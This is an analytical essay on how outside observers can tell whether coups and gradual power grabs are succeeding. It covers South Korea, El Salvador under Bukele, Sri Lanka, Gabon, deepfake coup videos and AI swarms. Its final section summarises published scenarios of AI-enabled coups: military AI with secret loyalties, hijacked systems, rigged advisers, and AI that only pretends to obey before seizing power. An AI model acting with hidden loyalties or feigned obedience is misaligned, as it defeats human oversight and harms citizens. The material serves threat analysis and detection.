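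Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* reports that by December 2026 prosecutors had indicted 75 people over martial law, 56 of them on insurrection charges. Courts sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years in prison and five senior commanders to between nine and 18 years. Trial courts acquitted 15 of those charged with insurrection. On 19 November the Supreme Court ruled that the declaration of martial law was plainly unconstitutional, but it narrowed the definition of insurrection. Prosecutors must now show that a defendant was at least willing to accept that his actions would undermine the constitutional order, not just that he knew they might.

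South Korean officers now know from these cases that obeying orders in a self-coup that fails can mean many years in prison, which should make them pay even closer attention to who is winning if a president tries this again. They also know that a colonel can receive a medal for holding his troops back and face an insurrection charge less than a year later. That may persuade some officers to refuse openly and early, which would make their choice much easier to observe. Others who have already obeyed the first order may conclude that stopping halfway won't protect them, which would give them more reason to carry on.

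## El Salvador since 2020: a takeover by legal steps

South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours, and one vote did most to end it. In El Salvador, the changes have come over several years, with no single decisive event. Since President Nayib Bukele took office in 2019, his allies have removed judges who ruled against him, the new judges have let him run for re-election, and the legislature has abolished the limit on presidential terms. In November 2026 he registered as a candidate for a third term.

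The tests used for faster attempts work badly here. Almost every measure since 2021 lasted more than a week, so the seven-day test would count each one as a success without measuring their combined effect. People also dispute which measures were illegal, and since May 2021 Bukele's party has chosen the judges who settle such disputes. Chin and Wright did not count Evo Morales's extension of term limits in Bolivia as a coup because the courts had approved it. By that reasoning, a leader who first takes control of the court can make his later actions legal.

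It is more useful to ask at each step whether any body could still reverse it, and whether officials and police obeyed that body.

| Date | Step | Who could reverse it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Bukele brings soldiers into the legislature | Constitutional court | He obeys the court |
| March–April 2020 | Police detain people for breaking quarantine | Constitutional court | Detentions continue despite three rulings |
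| May 2021 | Legislature removes the court's judges and the attorney general | The same judges | Police escort their replacements in |
| September 2021 | New judges allow immediate re-election | Nobody on appeal | Electoral tribunal accepts the ruling |
| March 2022 onwards | State of exception | Legislature, every 30 days | Legislature keeps renewing it |
| February 2024 | Bukele stands again | Voters | He wins easily |
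| July 2025 | Legislature allows indefinite re-election | No independent court | The amendment stands |

### Rulings obeyed, then ignored

In February 2020 Bukele wanted the legislature to approve a $109 million loan for his security plan. On Sunday 9 February he walked into the chamber with armed soldiers, took the seat of the legislature's president and said it was "very clear now who's in control" (Peña and Barrera, 2020, *The Day the Commander-in-Chief Militarized Congress*). The next day the Constitutional Chamber, the five Supreme Court judges who review laws and presidential acts, ordered him to stop using the security forces in this way. On Tuesday he said that he disagreed but would obey (Alemán, 2020, *El Salvador's Bukele Says He'll Obey High Court on Military*). The legislature had still not approved the loan. LatinNews' *Bukele orders military takeover of congress* (2020) described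 a sense that he had miscalculated, despite his bravado.

That Sunday achieved less than any later step, though someone watching for force would have picked it as the most dangerous moment. A much quieter change came within two months, when the government began defying the Supreme Court. On 26 March the court ruled that police could not hold people in quarantine centres merely for breaking the lockdown. It repeated this on 8 April, and the next day Bukele announced that violators would spend 30 days in a centre, or stay until doctors knew whether they were infected. On 15 April the court ordered him to comply, and within an hour he wrote that he could not. Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador President Defies Supreme Court* (2020) also records that the police announced on 10 April that the detentions were continuing.

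The police announcement was more worrying than Bukele's messages, because a president who rejects a ruling may be posturing, but continued detentions show that the ruling has no effect. This happened a year before the judges were removed, when a check of the formal institutions would have found the court intact.

A leader who defies a court can still lose power if another check works. In February 2018, President Abdulla Yameen of the Maldives disobeyed a Supreme Court order to free nine prisoners and reinstate twelve legislators, whose return would have given the opposition control of parliament. He lost the presidential election that September.

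### The night of 1 May 2021

Bukele's party won the legislative election of February 2021. In its first session, on 1 May, the new legislature removed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber by 64 votes out of 84. It then removed the attorney general, who had been investigating pandemic spending and Bukele's alleged negotiations with the gang MS-13.

*Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General*, by Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo, describes the hours that followed. The judges declared their removal unconstitutional about half an hour after the vote. At 21:35 a police officer ordered the guards at the Supreme Court to keep the old judges out, and the officer who received the order said he could not enforce it. Shortly before 23:00, police escorted the new judges into their offices. At 00:30 the police took over the attorney general's office for his replacement.

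So for about an hour and a half, an observer could reasonably have wondered whether the police would side with the judges. Like the presidential guard in Niger, the police controlled the entrance, and the people they let in held the office from then on.

The government had a legal argument, since the constitution allows two-thirds of the legislature to remove judges. Hernández (2021), in *The Mass Removal of Constitutional Judges in El Salvador*, accepts that this argument is formally sound but objects that judges can be removed only for causes set out in law, and that no law set any out. He adds that judges do no wrong by issuing a ruling that legislators disagree with, that the judges had no hearing, and that courts elsewhere had reviewed pandemic measures in much the same way. His objections seem strong, but the legislature had just replaced the only domestic body that could have upheld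 them.

Bukele's party soon extended its control to the lower courts. On 31 August the legislature dismissed all judges and prosecutors who were over 60 or had served for 30 years. According to Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador*, this affected a third of all judges, but the Supreme Court and the attorney general could grant exceptions. The exceptions may have mattered as much as the dismissals, because older judges who wanted to stay now needed approval from people Bukele's party had appointed.

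### From one more term to any number

On 3 September 2021 the new judges ruled that a president could serve a second consecutive term. *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) counts six constitutional provisions against this. The judges argued that the ban applied to the previous president, not the sitting one. The next day the electoral tribunal said it would comply because nobody could appeal the ruling (Aleman, 2021, *El Salvador court drops ban on presidential reelection*).

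Officials were obeying the court again, but this was no longer a sign that the court could restrain Bukele. Obedience to a ruling is evidence that a court can check power only if the ruling goes against someone who could have ignored it. The new ruling's one condition was that a president seeking re-election had to step aside six months before the new term. Bukele gave up little by complying. He took leave on 30 November 2023, and Semana's *¿Bukele para siempre?* notes that he left an acting president he trusted in his place.

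The state of exception began on 27 March 2022, after a wave of killings that the government blamed on gangs. It suspends the right to a legal defence, the 72-hour limit on detention without a court appearance, and the privacy of communications. On paper it is the easiest of these measures to reverse, because it lapses after 30 days unless the legislature extends it. But the expiry date gives little protection, because the same majority decides each time whether to extend the measure. On 24 November 2026 the legislature approved the 57th extension by 57 votes to 1, according to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026).

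The authorities have detained more than 93,000 people under these powers, and 90% of them have not had a trial, according to Búsqueda's *El presidente de El Salvador, Nayib Bukele, inscribe su candidatura* (2026). Prensa Libre's *Vigente desde 2022* (2026) reports that Amnesty International counted at least 470 deaths in custody by July 2026. Diario Co Latino's *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más* (2026) gives a Salvadoran legal aid group's figure of 580.

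Amending the constitution used to require votes by two successive legislatures, with an election in between. In April 2024 the outgoing legislature voted to let a single legislature amend it, and in January 2025 its successor ratified the change. On 31 July 2025 the legislature used the new procedure to allow indefinite re-election, lengthen the presidential term to six years and abolish the run-off. The process took three hours and 47 minutes. Olmedo points out that the revised procedure still forbade changes to the rules on re-election, so the legislature arguably broke a rule it had left in place.

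The January 2025 vote was a better warning than the legislature's July vote to end term limits, because it took away time that opponents could have used to organise. It cut the number of elections required between proposing a constitutional amendment and adopting it from one to zero. Observers can check this requirement in any constitution.

### Why each step looked reversible

At each stage, an optimist could point to a real legal limit on Bukele, but by the end of July 2025 none of these limits offered any protection. In May 2021 the constitution still barred him from a second consecutive term. That September, the new ruling allowed him only one more term. After the election of February 2024, any constitutional amendment still needed the approval of two legislatures.

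Such reassurances are tempting because the early losses of oversight seem minor when judged by their immediate effect. Suppose that four bodies can each undo an abuse of power, and that each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. It is 88% with three bodies, 75% with two, 50% with one and zero with none. Losing the first body lowers the probability by about six percentage points, while losing the last lowers it by fifty. Yet the early losses are the ones that the remaining bodies could still reverse.

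Control of one institution can be used to capture others. In El Salvador, the legislature replaced the court's judges and the attorney general in a single session, and the new judges then removed the obstacle to the president's re-election.

Foreign governments could have made up for some of this, but their attention faded. The US secretary of state called Bukele within a day of the judges' removal. When the legislature ended term limits four years later, most of the world said nothing, according to Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025).

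### A popular president

Bukele's supporters see these events as what voters asked for. His party promised "house cleaning" in its 2021 campaign, and in 2024 he won nearly 85% of the valid votes. El Salvador had 6,656 murders in 2015 and 82 in 2025 by the government's count (Associated Press, *El Salvador's ruling party clears the way for Bukele's 3rd term*, 2026). The deputy who proposed the 2025 amendment argued that mayors and legislators could already stand as often as they liked (La Nación, *Bukele buscará un tercer mandato consecutivo en 2027 en El Salvador*, 2026). Bukele says 90% of developed countries let their head of government seek re-election indefinitely. When he registered for 2027, he said eleven parties were free to compete, and he invited international observers (Associated Press, *Nayib Bukele inscribe candidatura para tercer mandato presidencial*).

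The comparison with developed countries is weak because many of them are parliamentary systems, where legislators can dismiss a prime minister at any time and courts can rule against him. The president's popularity is harder to discount. Olmedo cites survey figures showing that 67.3% of Salvadorans had at least some confidence in him, while 57.9% thought they could suffer for criticising him or the government. Fear may therefore inflate his ratings, but it probably does not explain most of such a large lead in a secret ballot.

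The fall in crime is a weaker argument for removing checks than it first appears, because murders had already fallen sharply while the old court was still in place. Official figures reported by Alemán show a drop from 9.2 murders a day in June 2019 to 3.8 in January 2020, two years before the state of exception. The later fall was also very large, though, and the state of exception may well have caused much of it.

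Critics look at who could stop Bukele. FIDH's *The collapse of democracy in El Salvador* (2025) argues that the legislature is no longer a separate power. The regional polling organisation Latinobarómetro now classes the country as a dictatorship or autocracy, according to Diario El Mundo's *Salvadoreños apoyan la democracia pero persiste indiferencia o preferencia por autoritarismo* (2026). The critics have the better case on whether a takeover is succeeding. Bukele's popularity explains why he wins elections now, but it doesn't show whether he would leave office after losing one. Nobody has been able to observe that, and the election of 28 February 2027 is unlikely to settle it because his opponents are weak.

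### Sri Lanka 2018: rulings that worked

On 26 October 2018 President Maithripala Sirisena of Sri Lanka dismissed his prime minister, Ranil Wickremesinghe, and appointed a former president, Mahinda Rajapaksa, in his place. Sirisena suspended parliament and then dissolved it. The Supreme Court put the dissolution on hold, and parliament met again on 14 November. Parliament voted to stop the new government from spending public money, and the Court of Appeal barred Rajapaksa and his ministers from exercising their offices. In December the Supreme Court ruled that the dissolution was unconstitutional. Rajapaksa gave way, and Wickremesinghe returned as prime minister on 16 December, just over seven weeks after his dismissal.

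The best early sign came a month before the final ruling, when parliament sat on the strength of a court order although the president had dissolved it. From then on, Rajapaksa needed money that parliament could refuse him and civil servants willing to take instructions from barred ministers. (AI systems that did the civil servants' work might have spared him the second problem.)

Leaders may obey a court mainly when they need something they cannot easily get by force. In February 2020 Bukele needed deputies to vote for his loan, and most of them had stayed away. Two months later he needed only the police to keep detaining people, so he could ignore the judges. Three episodes are too few to establish this, but they suggest that when a court rules against a leader, it is useful to ask whose cooperation the leader would lose by defying it.

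Also, even if a ruling is obeyed, it protects a country only from the current attempt. Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency in 2019, and in October 2020 parliament voted 156 to 65 to reverse most of a reform that had limited the president's powers.

### What democracy indices can add

The best-known measure of gradual change comes from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg. According to La Tercera's *Un declive “sin precedentes”*, about 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries on more than 600 attributes each year. V-Dem combines the ratings into indices and sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies.

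V-Dem did not publish its ratings for 2025 until March 2026. On that schedule, the removal of El Salvador's judges in May 2021 would have shown up in the ratings about ten months later, half a year after their replacements allowed re-election. This delay matters less when a takeover is slow. V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, estimates in El País' *EE UU pierde el estatus de democracia liberal* (2026) that suppressing democratic institutions took about four years in Hungary, eight in Serbia and ten in Turkey and India. Monthly tracker entries such as International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025) appear sooner, but they only describe events, so the reader must judge how much each one matters.

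Critics also dispute the ratings themselves. *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter, 2026) notes that some on the American right call V-Dem "Soros-funded". George Soros's foundation is one of many funders, alongside the World Bank and the European Commission, and V-Dem's funding doesn't prove that a score is wrong. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng made a more serious objection in 2024. They found little sign of a worldwide democratic decline in things anyone can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's defenders reply that such counts miss the subtler methods modern leaders use.

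El Salvador's case supports the defenders on this point. Counting elections held on time and won by large margins cannot distinguish a popular president from one nobody could remove. Someone has to judge whether the court is independent, and that judgment may be biased.

V-Dem asks its experts how often a government complies with important high-court decisions it disagrees with. This was the right question for El Salvador in 2020, but it became much less useful after May 2021, when the government had little reason to expect rulings it would want to disobey.

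## Gabon 2019 and the false coup reports of 2025: when the evidence may be forged

Nobody doubted that El Salvador's legislature had removed the judges, and people argued only about what it meant. In a faster attempt, observers may be unsure whether what they saw really happened. They now also have to consider deepfakes, realistic recordings fabricated or altered with AI. In the best-known case, in Gabon in 2019, people suspected a video was a deepfake, but it was probably genuine.

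### The president's New Year address

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in Saudi Arabia on 24 October 2018 and later went to Morocco to recover. His government disclosed so little that some people thought he was dead. On 31 December it released a video address by Bongo. *Gabon arrests four military officers after coup attempt* (Obangome, 2019) reports that he slurred his speech and seemed unable to move his right arm. Julie Owono, who runs the digital rights group Internet Without Borders, recalls in The Ballot's *Don't Trust Your Eyes, Don't Trust Your Ears* that people asked the group why he never blinked and why his mouth looked detached from his face. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a rival politician, declared the video a deepfake.

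Before dawn on 7 January, five soldiers took over the state radio station. Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, who described himself as deputy commander of the Republican Guard, announced a "national restoration council" and told people to occupy public buildings and airports, according to Mail & Guardian's *Gabon says coup bid thwarted as president abroad* (2019). Loyal soldiers used tear gas to disperse about 300 supporters who had gathered outside. Within hours the government had arrested four of the five.

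MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) concludes that the mere idea of deepfakes helped to destabilise Gabon. The plotters' statements only weakly support this. Ondo Obiang said the address had "reinforced doubts about the president's ability" to do his job. As translated in Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*, the plotters accused those around Bongo of displaying "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". They seem to have accepted that the man in the video was Bongo and objected to his condition. Owono later said they had claimed not to recognise him, but this doesn't fit the statements quoted at the time. The suspicion of forgery may have helped the plotters by making the government look dishonest, but there is no good evidence that it led any soldier to act.

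An observer that morning could judge the attempt without knowing whether the video was real. A lieutenant was leading it. He said that a high-ranking officer was in command, but none appeared. His own force, the Republican Guard, had surrounded the radio station with armoured vehicles. The 31% figure for an unknown major was therefore probably too high for this attempt. Bongo's freedom was only weak evidence that the attempt was failing, because he was abroad and the plotters could not have captured him.

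### What forensic analysis could establish

Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) report in *The State of Deepfakes* that forensic analysis found no signs of manipulation in the video. They worked for Deeptrace, which sold detection technology and had advised on the case. Other experts were more cautious. Experts consulted by Mother Jones in March 2019 could not establish that the video was a deepfake, partly because compression can hide traces of editing. Owono said later that experts still did not rule it out. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's odd appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

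A clean result is stronger evidence that a video is genuine when the method catches more forgeries. Suppose, using invented figures, that a method flags 60% of forgeries and 5% of genuine videos. It then gives a clean result for 40% of forgeries and 95% of genuine videos, so the likelihood ratio for forgery is 40/95, or about 0.42. Someone who had thought the video as likely forged as not should lower the probability of forgery to about 30%. If the method caught 95% of forgeries and still flagged 5% of genuine videos, that probability would fall to 5%.

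Even a perfect method of detecting forged video could not have settled the plotters' complaint that the president was unfit to govern, because a genuine video can show an unfit man. The method would also have had to produce a result within a week to influence anyone before the coup attempt.

Bongo's later appearances were more useful than the analysis. On 15 January he presided over the swearing-in of a new government, but the palace kept the press out and supplied its own photographs, and the 38 ministers who saw him owed him their jobs. AFP's *After months abroad, Gabon's Bongo swears in new government* (2019) notes that the ceremony did little to end public suspicion. On 23 March he flew home, and several thousand people watched him walk slowly with a stick at the airport. An AFP journalist saw him raise one arm and then the other, according to Africanews (2019). The ruling party had summoned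 the crowd, so its size was poor evidence of his popularity, but his appearance showed that he was alive and could move the arm that had seemed paralysed.

The government continued to weaken its own evidence. It blocked news sites that published questions about Bongo's health, and in 2019 it withdrew the accreditation of Radio France Internationale's correspondent, who had reported on his condition at a parade in August. Reporters' accounts that a president looks well are less convincing when they cannot safely publish signs that he is ill.

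### A coup in Paris

A video that appeared on TikTok on 9 December 2025 and later on Facebook showed a reporter in Paris announcing that an unnamed colonel had overthrown President Macron. Millions of people saw it that month. Abo Marq (2025) explains in *France’s Macron Upset With Facebook After Platform Refuses to Delete Fake Coup* that the reporter's channel, "Live 24", did not exist. News Central's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video* identifies the maker as an anonymous 17-year-old from Burkina Faso who used AI techniques he had learnt online.

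Published view counts for the video differ, perhaps because news outlets checked at different times. Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025) gives more than 12 million views on Facebook, and the OECD's incident record, *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025), gives 13 million. Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French ‘coup’* gives more than 16 million by the time the maker took the video down himself.

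On Sunday 14 December an African head of state sent Macron a Facebook message saying he was very worried. heise online's *Fake news about coup* reports that Facebook refused a request to block the video, saying it did not violate the platform's terms. On Wednesday morning the video was still online, with a small label warning that someone might have created or altered it digitally. It disappeared a few hours later, eight days after it first appeared on TikTok. Yoon's martial law in South Korea lasted six hours, so a correction this slow would come too late in a real attempt.

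The video did little damage in France, where people could see that no coup was happening. It also lacked what Singh looks for in a strong coup, since the colonel was neither named nor shown. Because its audience grew over days, even 12 million views did not create common knowledge among French officers the way a broadcast would have.

The head of state was right to ask someone who would know, but he asked Macron, whom a coup would have removed. Plotters holding Macron and his phone could have sent a reassuring reply. Calling his own country's embassy in Paris would have been a better check.

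The same forgery could be far more convincing in another country. Suppose the chance that a coup attempt is under way in France on a given day is one in a million, and seeing such a video multiplies the odds by 1,000. The chance then rises to only about one in a thousand. In a country where it starts at one in a thousand, the same video raises it to about one half. But the multiplier should be smaller there, because people also fabricate more coup reports about countries where coups are common.

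### Burkina Faso

Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in September 2022, in the country's second coup that year. In April 2025 his government arrested several officers amid rumours of another coup. Two months later a video circulated in which a supposed military attaché said that conspirators had offered her €500,000 to assassinate him. Fact-checkers at DUBAWA found that the video was AI-generated. They also found that footage falsely captioned as demonstrations for Traoré after the April arrests was real footage from Cameroon in 2014.

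Other fabrications made Traoré look more impressive. Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* examines a speech of more than 25 minutes, one version of which had 626,000 likes on Facebook. Full Fact and analysts convened by the human rights organisation WITNESS judged that it was almost certainly a deepfake. The likes may have come from real people, but Traoré probably never gave the speech. HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* traces the earliest uploads of seven such speeches to three YouTube channels and argues that the speeches did not originate in Africa. A foreign observer who took them as a sign of Traoré's standing among his own soldiers could have been badly misled.

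In early January 2026 regional outlets reported that security forces had foiled a plot against Traoré on the night of the 3rd. News Ghana (2026) doubted the reports because there had been many false coup claims the previous year, and because by 5 January the government had issued no formal statement and the BBC, Reuters and Al Jazeera had reported nothing. Caution was reasonable on that evidence, but reports of a real plot would have met the same doubt, and Traoré's crackdown on the press had left fewer people able to confirm one.

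### Believing a forgery and dismissing the truth

An observer can believe forged evidence, as the worried head of state did, or dismiss genuine evidence, as people in Gabon probably did when they called Bongo's address a deepfake. Guarding against one of these mistakes makes the other more likely.

In the earlier invented example, a serving general claims power on camera in 60% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If someone circulates a convincing forgery in half of the cases where no general does this, observers will see such a video in 80% of successful attempts (60% + half of 40%) and 60% of failed ones (20% + half of 80%). The likelihood ratio then falls to 80/60, or about 1.3. If forgeries appear in 90% of those cases, it falls to 1.04, and the video is almost useless as evidence.

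Under these assumptions, easy forgery makes the absence of a video less common, but it is still just as strong a sign that the plotters are failing. If forgeries appear half the time, observers see no video, real or forged, in 20% of successes and 40% of failures, which gives the same ratio of 0.5 as before.

The calculation assumes that forgeries are equally common in successful and failed attempts. Losing plotters probably have more reason to forge, since they have no real general to show. If only losing plotters forged the video, and they did so half the time, it would appear in 60% of both successes and failures and would not help tell them apart.

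An observer who ignores all video loses real information and becomes easier to manipulate. Plotters could tell garrisons that a president's live address is fake, and a government could say the same about a general's declaration. They would need people to believe them for only a few hours. In 2019 Henry Ajder, one of the Deeptrace researchers, thought a more tangible threat than forgery was that "the idea of deepfakes can be invoked to make the real appear fake". At the time, his company knew of no disinformation campaign that had used deepfakes. The 2025 cases show that forgery is now a practical problem too, but plotters and governments still need no technology to dismiss a real recording.

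### What the losing side cannot fake

How hard a sign is to fake depends on what the losing side would need to produce it. Expense is a weak deterrent when control of a state is at stake, and a teenager made the French video with no such incentive. The most trustworthy signs are therefore those a losing side cannot produce, however much it spends.

| Sign | What a losing side needs to fake it | How to check it |
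|---|---|---|
| Statement in the army's name | An email account | See whether named commanders repeat it in person |
| Video of a general or president | AI tools and some practice | Find independent people who saw him that day |
| Online support or crowd footage | Old footage or fake accounts | Ask reporters who are in the street |
| Announcement on the state channel | Control of the studio or signal | See who appears and whether broadcasts continue |
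| President live before independent witnesses | Witnesses willing to lie | Confirm that he did not choose them all |
| Control of a palace or airport | Troops who can hold it | Compare views from unconnected sources |

Taking over a real broadcaster is harder than making a video because plotters need soldiers in the building, as they had in Turkey. The most convincing signs in the table depend on a particular person or armed force being in a particular place.

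A distant observer sees only a report of such a sign, and somebody can forge the report. Shortly before the "Live 24" video, another false account of a French coup, passed off as a Radio France Internationale report, reached more than 3 million views. The observer should check whether the report appears on the outlet's own site or ask its correspondent. Officers may face a harder version of this problem if they rely on a military AI adviser that somebody has rigged to give false advice.

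A sign that is hard to fake can still be a poor guide to who is winning, as when the Turkish plotters held the Bosphorus Bridge. An observer can use the difficulty of faking a sign to judge whether the event happened, but not how much it changes each side's odds of winning.

Several signs that are easy to fake can be stronger evidence than one if they come from unconnected people. If three witnesses each provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, and their errors are independent, together they raise even odds to 27 to 1. If all three are repeating the same post, the odds rise only to 3 to 1, however many other accounts repeat it.

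### AI swarms

Large numbers of AI-controlled accounts could make it much harder to tell whether witnesses are unconnected. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm by five properties. The agents in a swarm keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying what they write, adapt in real time to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

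Older networks of fake accounts were expensive to run and often clumsy. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Investigators usually look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. AI agents could post at different times and in different voices, and could answer questions, which would remove much of that evidence. During a coup, an observer might then see hundreds of apparently local accounts describing the same troop movement, all run by one campaign.

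The paper also suggests that some operators would welcome exposure because it would make people doubt real accounts as well. During a coup attempt, genuine residents reporting gunfire might find that nobody believed them. But the paper predicts a partial remedy, since people who distrust anonymous accounts may rely more on professional journalists, who can be held responsible for what they publish.

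How much of this exists is uncertain. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* describes full-scale swarms as still theoretical. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of Mali and Ethiopia from October 2026, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of capability:

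- People use AI to write, translate or vary political messages.
- People direct a set of artificial personas, each with its own identity.
- AI agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision.
- AI agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work themselves.

They expect operations that mix people and AI to come before autonomous ones, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility and AI supplying volume and translation. This seems likely, especially because AI models perform unevenly in African languages. The same weakness also makes automated detection less reliable in those languages, so it does not simply protect their speakers.

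Their study forecasts risks rather than measuring them. The lack of clear evidence is only modestly reassuring, because an effective swarm would look like ordinary people. But a coup observer does not need to know how autonomous a campaign is, because fifty accounts controlled by one person are as misleading as fifty that an AI system runs by itself.

Mali and Ethiopia differ in who would be best placed to use such systems. In Mali, the army, armed groups and foreign governments compete for attention, and about 68% of journalists in one survey worried about censorship or censored themselves. Rumours during a coup attempt could come from many sides, with few reporters free to check them. Ethiopia's government has already organised a "media army" of paid activists and influencers, and supporters of the state have circulated AI-generated images and music to promote its claim to Red Sea access.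 AI could make this work faster and cheaper, so a sudden surge of messages supporting the government would be poor evidence of what people or soldiers thought.

Online campaigns also reach fewer people in these countries than their volume suggests. The study cites estimates that 36% of people in the African region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. It also cites a survey of 38 African countries in which radio was still the most widely used source of news. But journalists, officials and politicians are overrepresented among those online, and what they read can spread through radio and conversation to everyone else, who may then have no way to tell that the story began with a fake account.

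## Published scenarios of AI-enabled coups and what an observer would see

Forgery can hide what soldiers and officials are doing. If AI systems took over their work, observers would have less to see even if all the evidence were genuine. Forethought's report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed published account of how someone might seize power this way. The invented scenarios that illustrate its argument focus on how power changes hands and mostly don't specify what outsiders would notice.

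Forethought's argument begins with rulers' dependence on people who can refuse to cooperate. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *46*), Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. He argues that rulers in that position might use sufficiently powerful AI to replace the people who would not cooperate.

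Forethought identifies three things that could end this dependence. An institution might openly build its AI workforce to obey one person or a small group (a singular loyalty). An AI system might have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its stated purpose while being disposed to serve somebody else. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. These can reinforce one another. For example, auditors with weaker AI might fail to find a secret loyalty in a system from a company with much stronger AI.

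These scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. They do not assume that only one company has such AI, that the country is a democracy, or that the AI is really obedient. If AI systems only pretended to obey, Forethought thinks a coup might still succeed for a time, until the systems took power themselves. An observer using the seven-day test would then count the coup as a success even though the ruler had lost control.

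Forethought describes four ways of seizing power with military AI, and two more in which AI assists a self-coup or an ordinary military coup. The table lists what people outside the plot could see, as inferred from these scenarios.

| Path | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Disputes over whom the machines must obey | Machines carry out orders that soldiers might refuse | Court rulings no longer affect what they do |
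| Secretly loyal military systems | Probably nothing, unless an audit succeeds | Machines ignore their own commanders | Someone outside the chain of command directs them |
| Compromised military systems | Perhaps reports of security flaws | Some machines stop working and others change sides | Disagreement about who was responsible |
| Secret build-up of force | Factories and robots with no clear customer | An armed force appears that no ministry owns | That force patrols the capital |
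| Self-coup with AI help | AI replaces officials, including those who check the leader | Many legal steps and little open force | Elections may continue, but the leader cannot lose |
| Rigged AI adviser | Most officers rely on the same system | Garrisons stay quiet after identical advice | Officers compare notes and find that support was thinner |

### Machines that obey the head of state

In the scenario for a flawed command structure, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their makers train them to obey both him and the law but never settle which takes priority, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

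Much of this would happen in public. Davidson points out on the AXRP podcast that such a leader can claim a legitimate reason for each step, so he doesn't need to act in secret. He would also use no more force than he needed, so that people would continue to see him as legitimate. The machines might clear a protest that soldiers would have refused to, and the leader would ignore more and more of the limits on his power until everyone understood that nobody could stop him. An observer might not be able to identify a single moment when the attempt began.

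South Korea's National Assembly defeated martial law partly because its vote changed what soldiers could lawfully do. A robot would stop after such a vote only if it ranked the law above the president's orders, in which case it might stop sooner than the soldiers in Seoul did. The best evidence would therefore be the rules that govern the robots, which an observer might be able to read months before anyone gave an illegal order. An observer should think a self-coup more likely to succeed if the government keeps those rules secret, or if officials cannot say what the robots would do when the president and the legislature disagree.

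### Hidden loyalties and hijacked machines

In Forethought's scenario for secret loyalties, a fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that have passed rigorous security tests but are secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House. The generals find they cannot override the robots, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

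Outsiders would have almost no evidence of a coup until the robots moved. Even then, a ring of robots around the White House could look like protection, much as armoured vehicles at the palace gate in Niamey could have meant either protection or a coup. The clearest sign of a coup would be that the robots did not obey their own commanders. If the defence secretary publicly ordered them back to base and they stayed where they were, an observer could rule out protection as the explanation.

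Reeves would look like a weak plotter by the older signs, because he is a civilian with no troops and no general appears beside him. An observer who gave him the same 31% chance as an unknown major would badly underestimate him, since he would already control much of the army's equipment. Observers might also take time to learn that he was responsible, especially if he ruled through a front man.

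Someone who broke into military systems could produce a similar scene without any hidden loyalty. In Forethought's scenario, a president opposed by his legislature uses superior hacking capabilities to disable some of the military's AI systems and imposes martial law with the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says the possible culprits include foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the systems and people already in office. It adds that hacking would appeal to an enemy because it could give the attacker control of a country's forces as well as disable them.

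With so many suspects, identifying the attackers could take much longer than in Turkey, where the prime minister identified them as part of the army after about 75 minutes. A president who had hijacked the machines himself could blame a foreign power and declare martial law, and for some hours he would look like the defender. His next actions would then matter more to an observer than who had hijacked the machines. A president who was really defending the state would have little reason to close the legislature or keep independent investigators away from the machines.

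### A private army

Building an army has always been slow and visible because it takes many people. Forethought argues that AI could make it fast and secret by doing the research and manufacturing. In its scenario, a company replaces its employees with AI, takes in trillions of dollars and acquires a vast number of factories, along with robots that can do almost any job. When officials who are worried about the company's monopoly power move to split it up, its chief executive has the robots make tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital.

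Very little of this build-up is secret. Thousands of people would see the factories, and investors would study the accounts. The company could hide how it intended to use the factories, but it may not form that intention until the government threatens it. Forethought therefore recommends that overseers judge a factory by what it could produce rather than what it currently makes. An observer could apply the same rule, but would then raise the alarm about many harmless manufacturers.

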